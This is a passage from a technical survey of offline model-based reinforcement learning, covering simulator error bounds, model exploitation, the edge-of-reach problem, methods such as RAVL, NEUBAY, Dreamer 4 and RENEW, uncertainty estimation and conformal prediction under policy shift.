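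Janner and colleagues tested several rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule gradually raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The learned simulator was still fairly accurate after 200 steps, yet rollouts of that length trained worse policies than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. When the researchers replayed one 450-step hopping sequence in the learned simulator 1,000 times, the predictions spread apart and the regular hopping motion gradually disappeared.

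Short rollouts also seemed to prevent model exploitation. On Hopper, a policy's rewards in the simulator closely tracked its rewards in the true environment, and across all tasks the simulator tended to underestimate reward. But MBPO kept adding real experience, which corrects the simulator in the states the policy visits, so this result is weaker evidence about offline training.

### How errors accumulate

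The standard bound on the error of a value calculated in a simulator is the *simulation lemma*, which dates from 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V(s) is the total discounted reward that a policy earns from state s in the real environment, and V̂(s) is what the same policy earns in the simulator. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for one step. ε_T is the largest sum of absolute errors in the probabilities of all next states, so half of ε_T is the largest share of probability that the simulator gives to the wrong next states.

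The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. By the lemma, reward errors can add up in proportion to this horizon, and transition errors in proportion to its square. Transition errors can add up faster because one wrong transition can change every later reward, and a new error can occur at each step.

With γ at 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and no policy can earn more than 100 in total. Suppose the simulator predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The lemma's bound on the error is then 99, which barely narrows the range of possible true values. If the simulator misplaces 5%, the bound is 495, although the error cannot exceed 100.

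Lobel and Parr explain why the bound is so loose. The usual proof assumes that the simulator can misplace another 1% at every step without limit, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the real and simulated distributions of states overlap. If at least 99% of the overlap survives each step, at least 90% remains after 10 steps and 37% after 100. This gives a tighter bound:

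|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the example, the largest possible error falls from 99 to about 50 for the 1% simulator, and from 495 to 83 for the 5% one. Lobel and Parr construct a case where the error equals the bound, so no better bound is possible from the same information. In that case, the real agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while the simulated agent has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state with no reward from then on.

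A developer who chooses the policy that scores best in the simulator can lose up to twice the bound, because the simulator's estimates may be too low for the policy that is best in reality and too high for the chosen one. For the 1% simulator, twice the bound is 99.5 out of a possible 100.

These bounds assume that the whole task runs in the simulator. Janner and colleagues derived a bound for short rollouts that start from logged states. Let ε_π be the largest difference, over all states, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data, and let ε_m be the simulator's error on the states that the old policy visited. Extending a rollout from k steps to k + 1 reduces the possible loss in proportion to γᵏ · ε_π, because the new policy then controls more of the experience, but also increases it in proportion to ε_m + 2ε_π. The increase is always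 larger, so the possible loss is smallest when rollouts have length zero, which means not using the simulator.

Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic, because it makes no allowance for the simulator's ability to generalize. They measured the simulator's error on new policies directly and found that simulators fitted to more data lost less accuracy as the policy changed. If ε_m′ is the error on the states that the new policy visits, their revised bound favours one more step whenever

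ε_m′ < γᵏ · ε_π

If γ is 0.99 and ε_π is 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps when ε_m′ is 0.05, 11 steps when it is 0.09 and zero when it is above 0.1. A small change in accuracy can therefore make the best length several times longer or shorter. An offline developer can't apply this rule with confidence, because measuring ε_m′ requires running the new policy in the real environment.

### When a simulator ranks policies wrongly

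Training selects a policy by comparing values, so an error in a value does harm only if it changes the comparison. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation in these terms. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

where J is the expected total reward in the real environment and Ĵ the expected total reward in the simulator. In the maze with the faulty wall, π takes the real route to the goal and π′ walks into the wall, which the simulator wrongly treats as a shortcut.

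The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists. If the developer is choosing from a set of policies that includes every slight variation of at least one policy, a simulator can avoid exploitation only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or if either the simulator or the real environment gives every policy the same value.

The proof treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, one direction of change raises the real reward fastest, and one raises the simulated reward fastest. If the two directions differ anywhere in the set, some small change to the policy raises the simulated reward and lowers the real one, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the set, the paper shows that the two rankings agree for all policies, including those outside the set.

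The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward function is the same in both environments. Reversed pairs exist even among policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so limiting the agent to good policies does not avoid the problem. They also exist among policies that choose one action almost every time. A short list of candidate policies can be safe. The paper gives a task with three policies that every possible simulator would rank correctly, but nobody has found general conditions that guarantee this for finite lists.

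The theorem does not show how much harm a reversal causes, because the definition counts any reversal, even one between two policies whose real rewards differ by a millionth. The theorem also does not show that training will end with the worse policy of a reversed pair, since the policy that is best in the simulator may also be best in reality. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

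Its examples show that harm depends on more than the size of the simulator's errors. They use a task with three states in which a policy can earn at most 10. One simulator misplaced up to 81% of the probability at a step, and its largest reversal was 0.66. This means that, for some pair of policies, one earned at least 0.66 more in the real environment while the other earned at least 0.66 more in the simulator. Another simulator misplaced at most 64%, but its largest reversal was 4.35. It was more accurate but did more harm because its errors had a greater effect on the comparison between policies.

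To deal with size, the paper calls a simulator *ε-exploitable* if both differences in a reversed pair are larger than ε. It then uses Lobel and Parr's bound to derive a *safe horizon*:

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

Here δ is the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces for any state and action, and rewards are again between 0 and 1. If the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most H, no reversal larger than ε can occur. With δ at 1% and ε at 1, H is 11, or a γ of about 0.91. For the same guarantee with γ at 0.99, the developer would need a simulator that never misplaces more than about 0.01% of the probability.

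The safe horizon limits how far ahead the agent's objective extends, not how many steps a rollout runs. Developers meet the limit by lowering the discount factor γ, which gives late outcomes less weight. For a sepsis patient who may die on the third day, discounting that death more heavily could remove the reason for using reinforcement learning.

### The edge of reach

Developers of offline methods have usually guarded against simulator errors by keeping rollouts short and penalizing uncertain predictions. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that short rollouts cause a different failure, even when the simulator is perfect.

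Suppose the log contains states A and B, and rollouts run for two steps:

- From A: A → B → C, stop.
- From B: B → C → D, stop.

Each arrow gives one training example. The example updates the estimated value of the state on the arrow's left towards a target that includes the estimated value of the state on its right.

| State | Does training update its value? | Do other states' targets use its value? |
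|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes, in the rollout from B | Yes |
| D | No | Yes |

State C is harmless even though the rollout from A ends there, because the rollout from B continues from it. No rollout continues from D. If no policy can reach D before the last step from any logged state, D is an *edge-of-reach* state. Training never corrects the network's value estimate for D, and bootstrapping spreads the error to C, B and A. An action missing from the log causes the same failure, but here the whole state lacks training examples. The policy also learns to head for the edge-of-reach states with the most overestimated values, so later rollouts visit them more often.

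To separate this problem from simulator errors, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned simulator in the standard procedure with the true dynamics and left everything else unchanged, including the short rollouts. They used standard datasets from three simulated robots, where a score of 100 corresponds to an expert. The "mixed" datasets come from an agent's training history, and the "medium-expert" datasets combine mediocre and expert behaviour. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes uncertain predictions, with RAVL, which Sims and colleagues propose.

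| Dataset | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |

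On Hopper medium-expert, replacing the learned simulator with a perfect one cut MOBILE's score from 112.6 to 6.1, but the score did not drop on the HalfCheetah mixed dataset. The failure occurs only if edge-of-reach states exist and the policy's rollouts reach them.

The cause is the loss of the uncertainty penalty, not the accuracy itself. With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOBILE and all similar methods fall to zero. Uncertainty is usually highest far from the log, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to be. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mainly been protecting agents from these states by accident. The rewards in their rollouts support this. With a learned simulator and no penalty, the networks learned enormous values. False rewards could explain those values only if the rewards were around 100 million, but they stayed below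 10.

The researchers tested the explanation more directly on a toy task with an exact simulator, in which the agent moves around a plane, starting inside a central square. Full episodes last 30 steps, but the training rollouts stopped after 10. Performance rose for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to drift towards places it had never visited. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. When the researchers supplied the correct values at those states alone, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

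In practice nobody knows the correct values, so RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, substitutes a cautious estimate. It trains N value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ · min over i of Qⁱ(s′, π(s′))

The estimates differ most where training data are missing, as with BCQ's two value networks. Taking the lowest estimate therefore changes values little in familiar states but sharply lowers them in edge-of-reach states. An added term in the training loss keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

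An earlier method, EDAC, applies the same minimum to logged data alone, where it penalizes any action unlike the recorded ones. RAVL is less restrictive because its rollouts include the current policy's actions, so it mainly penalizes states from which no rollout continues. On HalfCheetah's medium dataset, RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC scored 65.9.

RAVL doesn't correct false transitions. Sims and colleagues note that learned simulators are very accurate on these benchmarks, so the edge-of-reach problem is the main one there. A simulator fitted to a few thousand patients may well have both false transitions and the edge-of-reach problem, and Sims and colleagues leave open how to balance the remedies.

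### Long rollouts that stop where the simulator is uncertain

A developer can also reduce the damage by making rollouts longer, because the final estimate then counts for less. For a rollout of H steps, the training target for the first state is

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_H + γᴴ Q(s_H, a_H)

The simulator predicts every reward in the target, and only the last term is a bootstrapped value estimate. With γ at 0.99, that estimate's weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64, 0.08 after 256 and 0.006 after 512. Overestimating the final value by 100 adds 95 to the target of a 5-step rollout and about 8 to that of a 256-step rollout.

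*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEUBAY, a method based on this idea. NEUBAY fits 100 simulators to the log, and each rollout uses one of them throughout. It measures uncertainty by how much all 100 disagree and stops a rollout when this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, but it does not penalize unfamiliar actions or uncertain predictions. By default, the threshold is the highest uncertainty found for any state-action pair in the log.

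Long rollouts also needed a more stable simulator. Ni and colleagues added layer normalization, which limits how far one step can move the predicted state by rescaling the signals inside the network to a fixed overall size. In a test on HalfCheetah, predictions diverged after about 10 steps without layer normalization, but stayed within bounds with it, and errors grew much more slowly.

Across 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout length ranged from 64 to 512 steps, and the maximum ranged from 256 to 1,000. The researchers then lowered the threshold to stop rollouts sooner. The table gives average scores, with the threshold expressed as the share of logged state-action pairs whose uncertainty falls below it.

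| Tasks | 100% (default) | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL datasets (12) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL datasets (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

Scores fell when the threshold was lowered, even though a lower threshold keeps only the predictions on which the simulators agree most. If simulator errors had been the main danger, scores should have risen. At 90%, scores were close to zero on 16 datasets, where the estimated values were far higher than the rewards the agents earned. This matches Sims and colleagues' explanation, because shorter rollouts put more weight on the final value estimate and NEUBAY has no penalty to keep that estimate down.

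The result is compatible with Janner and colleagues' finding that 200-step rollouts did worse than short ones. Their rollouts had a fixed length and continued into regions where the simulator was unreliable. Their agent also kept collecting real experience, which could correct overestimated values, so it had less to gain from long rollouts.

NEUBAY's results do not show that long rollouts are better in general. The method had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and only three of those gains were statistically significant. On the D4RL walking and running tasks it averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. Across all six maze datasets it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best competing method that also trains on a learned simulator. NEUBAY did best on logs of poor or varied behaviour and was weakest on narrow logs, where it was among the best methods on only 3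 of 15 datasets. On Hopper's medium dataset it scored 54.2, about half the best method's 110.8.

Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing the trained policies in the true environment. This is common in offline research, and the competing methods were tuned the same way, but a hospital could not choose settings like this. Ni and colleagues list a selection method that needs only the log as future work.

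The right rollout length thus depends on how the developer handles the final estimate. Short rollouts are reasonable with a cautious estimate such as RAVL's. Without one, rollouts need to be long, and the simulator has to stay accurate throughout. In either case, the developer can check for impossibly high value estimates without any real trials. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so an estimate of 1,000 must be wrong. Ni and colleagues advise monitoring values during training, and lowering γ or slowing down part of the learning if they climb too high.

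### Learning Minecraft from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent trained offline in a simulator. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent chooses based on the screen image. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds without any human data, but it needed up to 100 million steps of play in the real game.

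Dreamer 4 learns in three phases:

1. The simulator learns to predict the next video frame from recordings of play. Only a small part of the video has to include the player's actions.
2. The network also learns to predict the recorded actions and rewards for each task, which yields a policy that imitates the players.
3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on rollouts in the simulator, which itself no longer changes.

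The third phase includes several protections against the failures described above. The agent starts every rollout from a recorded situation, and only one from each, to keep the situations varied. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the second phase's imitating policy. A value estimate still covers the rewards beyond the end of the rollout, but the policy update uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this to balance tasks with different reward scales. It should also limit how much a single, greatly exaggerated value can change the policy.

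Other design choices keep the simulator accurate over many frames. The network predicts each clean frame directly, because a common alternative in video generation caused small errors that built up. During rollouts, the researchers add a little noise to the past frames to make the simulator less sensitive to flaws in its own output. They also hide the current task from the part of the network that predicts the future, so that only the actions can influence what happens next. Otherwise the simulator might learn that players who want a diamond tend to find one, and predict a diamond whatever the agent does. This is the same error as in the prize-or-frog game, where the recorded choice revealed where the prize was.

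Dreamer 4 shows that a policy can improve on recorded behaviour in Minecraft, a complex visual world, without practising there. It is weaker evidence that the same approach would work in fields such as medicine, because Minecraft has the same fixed rules in every recording and its screen shows most of what a player reacts to. Testing the finished agent in the real game also carried no risk.

### Repairing the simulator

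People may still be able to recognise a simulator's errors in regions where no one can collect more data. RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested on faulty mazes and other small environments, uses such judgements to correct the simulator itself. A labeller sees two imagined transitions and picks the more physically realistic one. The labeller must judge realism rather than success at the task, because a labeller who prefers success might choose a shortcut through a wall and reinforce the fault.

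Training then adjusts the simulator to give the preferred transition a higher probability. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers one transition over another is its probability divided by the sum of both probabilities. If the simulator gives a realistic step a probability of 0.2 and a step through a wall 0.6, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the realistic step is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. When the labeller does prefer it, training raises the 0.2 and lowers the 0.6.

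A single comparison contains little information. When trained from scratch on small environments, the simulator needed about a million comparisons to match what it learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a simulator already fitted to data and collects comparisons mostly for states where the predictions of several copies of it differ. The table shows the percentage of transitions the simulator predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes, before and after 1,600 comparisons.

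| Maze | Before repair | Comparisons from random states | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Choosing comparisons well can also keep training from making the simulator less accurate. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, training on 100,000 comparisons from random states raised the simulator's error from 0.038 to 0.043, apparently by overwriting correct predictions. With RENEW, the error fell to 0.026.

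In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions supplied the labels instead of people, so the results don't account for human mistakes. People can easily see that a robot has passed through a wall, but they would find it much harder to say which of two blood pressure readings is more realistic after a dose of vasopressor. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured how accurate the simulator became but did not test whether agents trained in it earned more real reward.

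That difference matters because training may steer a policy toward the transitions that remain wrong. The safe horizon depends on the worst error for any state and action, not on the average. If a simulator puts all its probability on a wrong outcome for a single state and action, δ is 1 and H falls to 1 + ε, however accurate the simulator is elsewhere. A maze simulator that is right 97% of the time can still contain a false gap in a wall that leads to the goal. RENEW will detect that gap only if the copies of the simulator make different predictions there, and they may all have learned the same mistake.

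## Measuring how uncertain the learner is

Several remedies depend on knowing where the learner is likely to be wrong. NEUBAY, for example, stops a rollout when its simulators disagree too much. A developer may want an uncertainty score to track any of three quantities:

- *the simulator's error*, which is the difference between the predicted and the real next state and reward;
- *the value function's error*, which is the difference between the estimated and the true future reward;
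- *the distance from the data*, which is how far a state and action are from the nearest recorded ones.

A step's distance from the log, the simulator's error and the value function's error canLead to different judgments about which steps are uncertain. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) found that simulators of two robots were sometimes confident and accurate far from the log. One of their best uncertainty scores was higher for a step with a large simulator error than for a step without one 90% of the time, but higher for a step far from the log than for a closer one only 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. The value function can also be badly wrong where the simulator is exact, as in edge-of-reach states.

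### Disagreement among simulators

An *ensemble* is a set of models that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Their predictions come together where there are enough data and otherwise depend largely on the starting weights, so the standard deviation of the predictions is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five simulators predict the reward for two actions:

| Action | Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation |
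|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Unfamiliar | 0, 4, 1, 5, −2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Ni and colleagues tried this on a two-armed slot machine, with only one arm appearing in the log. The models' disagreement was about 10 times as large for the arm missing from the log. An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single simulator.

Outcomes can also vary because the world is random. To keep the two apart, each simulator i predicts a mean, μᵢ, and a standard deviation for the noise, σᵢ. The total uncertainty is then

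total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first term is predicted noise and the second is disagreement. If every simulator predicts noise of 2.6 for the familiar action and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one, the total standard deviation is 2.6 for both. More records would reduce the uncertainty only for the unfamiliar action, so the second term alone is better for finding gaps in the data.

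This separation requires a training loss that teaches the network the right amount of noise. The usual one, for a real outcome y, is

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first part of the usual loss penalizes large noise estimates, and the second penalizes estimates that are too small for the errors that occur. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined RWM-U, a published simulator of a four-legged robot, and found a different loss in its code. This loss squares the error of a sample drawn from the predicted distribution, which averages (μ − y)² + σ². The average is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy the world is. In a test with known noise, a network trained with this loss underestimated the noise by a factor of 22, while one trained with the usual loss came within 2% of the true level. RWM-U's policy training uses only the disagreement, so the faulty noise estimates do not affect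 it.

### Disagreement among value functions

A developer can also measure the spread of several value networks' estimates of Q(s, a). As in BCQ and RAVL, the estimates differ most where training data are missing. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) reports a larger spread for random actions than for logged ones. In a toy task with an exact simulator, Sims and colleagues found a much larger spread at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere. The extra networks add little running time because they can run in parallel. RAVL took about 13% less time per round of training than MOBILE, which needs additional simulator predictions to calculate uncertainty.

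The spread is only useful if the networks are sufficiently independent. Many methods train all of them towards one shared target, such as the mean of their next-state estimates minus the standard deviation. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved that this target can make value estimates too optimistic. A lower target in one state can raise a network's estimate in another, just as a fitted straight line can rise at one end when a data point at the other end moves down. The intended penalty acted as a bonus in 221 of the 1,000 small random examples they generated.

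The remedy is to train each network towards its own next-state estimate and subtract the standard deviation only when the policy uses the values. Disagreement between the networks about a distant state then also reaches the earlier states that lead to it. Ensembles that save computation by sharing parts of a network did well on simple tasks but failed on harder ones. RAVL also uses a shared target, but the proof covers only targets that use the mean minus the standard deviation, so it does not show how often RAVL would have the problem with shared targets.

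### Cheaper measures

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. This method leaves it on after training, runs the same input several times and measures the spread of the outputs. Like an ensemble, it detects a lack of training data near the input, but all the runs use the same trained weights, so they can make the same errors. Each additional run requires the computation of one more prediction. With only three runs and normally distributed outputs, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by nearly half.

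A *density model* estimates how common a state-action pair is in the data. One type, the variational autoencoder, compresses each pair into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Its score, the *evidence lower bound*, combines how accurate the reconstruction is with how typical the compressed numbers are. This requires one extra network and one pass through it per pair. The score detects pairs that are far from the data, but it doesn't measure whether the simulator's predictions are right.

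*Random network distillation* measures unfamiliarity by training a network on the logged data to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network's error on a new pair is the uncertainty score. The method requires training one network and running both for each prediction. Like a density model, it detects unfamiliar inputs but not false transitions.

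### A filter in three layers

Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, combined several of these measures in a method called MoReBRAC. It discards a generated transition if it fails any of three checks:

1. A variational autoencoder checks whether the state and action resemble the data.
2. A sensitivity test slightly changes the state and action and checks whether the simulator's prediction changes too much.
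3. Monte Carlo dropout, with three runs, checks whether the predictions spread too widely.

The autoencoder's score also determines when a rollout stops and how much to reduce the rewards of transitions that pass. Agand and Chen removed one component at a time and measured the average score of the trained policies on three simulated robots.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 76.9 |
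| Without the autoencoder | 29.6 |
| Without reduced rewards | 66.7 |
| Without dropout | 72.6 |
| Without the sensitivity test | 75.3 |

The autoencoder mattered most, but the drop of 47 points does not measure the first check alone, because the stopping rule and the reduced rewards also depend on the autoencoder. The effect of the sensitivity test could be due to chance, because each average comes from only three training runs. The experiment measured reward, not whether the checks rejected the false transitions.

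MoReBRAC helped most on logs of random behaviour, where it averaged 23.0, compared with 18.7 for ReBRAC, a similar method without generated data. However, Agand and Chen trained the simulator on logs of all qualities, including expert ones, which a developer with only random logs could not do. On expert logs, MoReBRAC did slightly worse than ReBRAC, scoring 102.4 against 106.1. Across all logs, its average of 76.9 was no better than the 77.2 of SAC-RND, which uses random network distillation and no simulator.

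### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble reflects uncertainty about their parameters but not the limits of a design they share. If the true effect of a drug levels off at high doses but every model can represent only a straight line, they will all predict nearly the same wrong effect.

Ensemble disagreement underestimates error more when the members share parameters. The five members of RWM-U's ensemble share 89% of their parameters. Singh compared ensembles of this design with ensembles of fully separate networks on four held-out trajectories. For one-step predictions, the squared error was 7.6 times what the disagreement implied for the ensembles with shared parameters and 2.6 times for those with separate networks. The separate networks also had more parameters in total, which may explain some of the improvement.

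Confounded data mislead every member of an ensemble in the same way, so simulators fitted to the prize-or-frog log would agree exactly. Perfect simulators would also agree, even if the value function were wrong, so a developer who uses short rollouts needs to measure the value function's uncertainty as well.

### Checking a measure against real errors

A developer can test an uncertainty measure on recorded data before relying on it:

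1. Divide the log into whole trajectories, and use separate ones to fit the simulator, choose its settings and test the measure. *Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* (2026) uses such a division to choose between correcting an old simulator and fitting a new one. The test trajectories should come from a different policy, such as that of another hospital's doctors.
2. At every test step, calculate the uncertainty score and the simulator's real error.
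3. Check the ranking with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if higher scores always go with larger errors and about 0 if the two are unrelated.
4. Compare the result with a score that costs nothing, such as the number of steps since the rollout began.
5. Check the *calibration*, which is whether the errors are as large as the score implies. If they follow a normal distribution, 68% should be within one predicted standard deviation and 95% within two. Do this separately for each rollout length.

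In 2021, Lu, Ball and colleagues made the first broad comparison of rankings. They fitted ensembles of simulators to one log and measured errors on logs from other policies. In a harder test, they trained policies in the simulator without any protection, chose the five whose rewards the simulator most overestimated, and replayed their simulated steps in the true environment. The table gives the Spearman correlations for two simulated robots.

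| Measure | HalfCheetah, other logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, noise and disagreement combined | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two mean predictions | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
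| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The simple standard deviation did best, but on HalfCheetah even its correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 for policies that exploited the simulator, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch. Testing a measure on other policies' logs can therefore make it look better than it will be in training. Predicted noise did fairly well even though these environments are deterministic, presumably because the networks predicted more noise where they fitted the data poorly.

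The comparison also changed how researchers set up their methods. MOPO, an earlier method, used the largest predicted noise and rollouts of at most five steps. Lu, Ball and colleagues used the standard deviation and 20-step rollouts, with the same settings for every task, and raised the average score by 43%, to 49.0. Tuning the settings for each task raised it to 65.2. The best settings ranged from 6 to 13 models and from 5 to 47 steps. The researchers found them by testing policies in the true environment. No single number of models gave the best ranking everywhere.

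An ensemble's disagreement can rank predictions by error well and still be poorly calibrated. Singh tested RWM-U's published ensemble on 20 recorded trajectories. Over 100-step rollouts, disagreement had a 0.90 correlation with error, higher than a simple step counter had. But only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, instead of the expected 68%. To reach 68%, a developer would have to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 for one step, 31 for 100 steps and 42 for 368 steps, so no single correction works for every rollout length.

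One reason is that RWM-U averages the five predictions at each step and gives every member this average as its next input, which keeps the members from drifting apart. When each member continued from its own predictions, 33% of errors were within one standard deviation. With a separate correction for each rollout length, the expected 68% were within one standard deviation, but only 84% were within two, instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than a normal distribution implies. On trajectories kept out of training, such corrections passed only 72 of 180 checks. These results come from one robot with one gait, and Singh trained no policy, so they do not show how much the poor calibration would harm an agent's performance.

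### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's predictions into intervals that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate, without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. In the simplest version, the developer keeps some records out of training and ranks the model's errors on them by size. With 99 such records, the 90th smallest error gives a 90% interval. If that error is 8 points of blood pressure, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 8 points. A new patient's error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee requires the new patient to come from the same distribution as the records.

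A new policy can break this condition. Suppose doctors gave high doses to 10% of patients, and the model's errors are at most 5 points after low doses and spread evenly between 5 and 15 points after high doses. An interval of plus or minus 5 points covers 90% of the recorded cases. If a new policy gives high doses to 40% of patients, the same interval covers only 60% of its cases.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each record by the *density ratio*, its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The weight is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 for high doses and 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 for low ones. The weighted interval is plus or minus 12.5, which covers 90% of the new policy's cases, including all the low doses but only 75% of the high ones. Coverage can differ between doses because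 the guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to each kind of action.

Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. The effective number of records is approximately

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 100 records in this example, it is 100² / 200 = 50. In a test on aircraft-wing noise, Tibshirani and colleagues found that a shift reduced the coverage of 90% intervals to 82.2%. Using known weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, though it varied more between trials.

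Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, applied the method to a simulator of a robot arm. For a new policy, the density ratio is the product of two ratios:

w(s, a) = [ d_new(s) / d_log(s) ] × [ π_new(a | s) / π_log(a | s) ]

Here d is how often a policy visits a state, and π is the probability that it chooses the action there. In the strongest shift the researchers tested, ordinary 90% intervals covered only 55.0% of outcomes. Weighting by the known ratios raised coverage to 91.0%. Ratios estimated by a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones gave 90.9%. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had created the shift from a single feature and gave the classifier that feature. The weighting also reduced the effective sample size from 500 records to 73.

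The guarantee is exact only when the ratio is known (*KMM-CP*, 2026), and in practice it usually isn't. Mittal and Gupta prove that using an estimated ratio can reduce coverage by as much as the *total variation distance* between the true new distribution and the one the estimated weights imply. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If it is 15%, the guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval falls to 75%.

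Estimating the ratio is especially hard offline. The first factor depends on which states the new policy visits, and before deployment the developer can learn this only from the simulator whose errors are in question. For a single step from recorded states, the first factor is 1, but the developer still has to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each dose. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls the difficulty of evaluating such ratios in high dimensions a major obstacle to practical use. The guarantee does not apply if the new policy takes actions that never appear in the log.

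Even when the ratio is known, a rare action can make the interval depend heavily on what happened to one patient. Suppose a new policy acts like the doctors 95% of the time and otherwise chooses a dose that appears in one of every 10,000 records. The weight for that dose is 0.95 + 0.05 / 0.0001, or about 501. A log of 10,000 records contains about one such case, which accounts for 5% of the total weight. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that the standard guarantee is an average over all the sets of records a developer might have drawn. Coverage may be much lower for the set actually in use.

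Capping the weights makes the interval more stable but changes the distribution it is valid for. In Mittal and Gupta's test, a cap of 5 raised the effective number of records from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage from 90.9% to 83.8%. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) apply the cap while learning the ratio, estimate how much probability the cap removes, and raise the target coverage to compensate. In the rare-dose example, a cap of 20 would remove about 4.8% of the probability.

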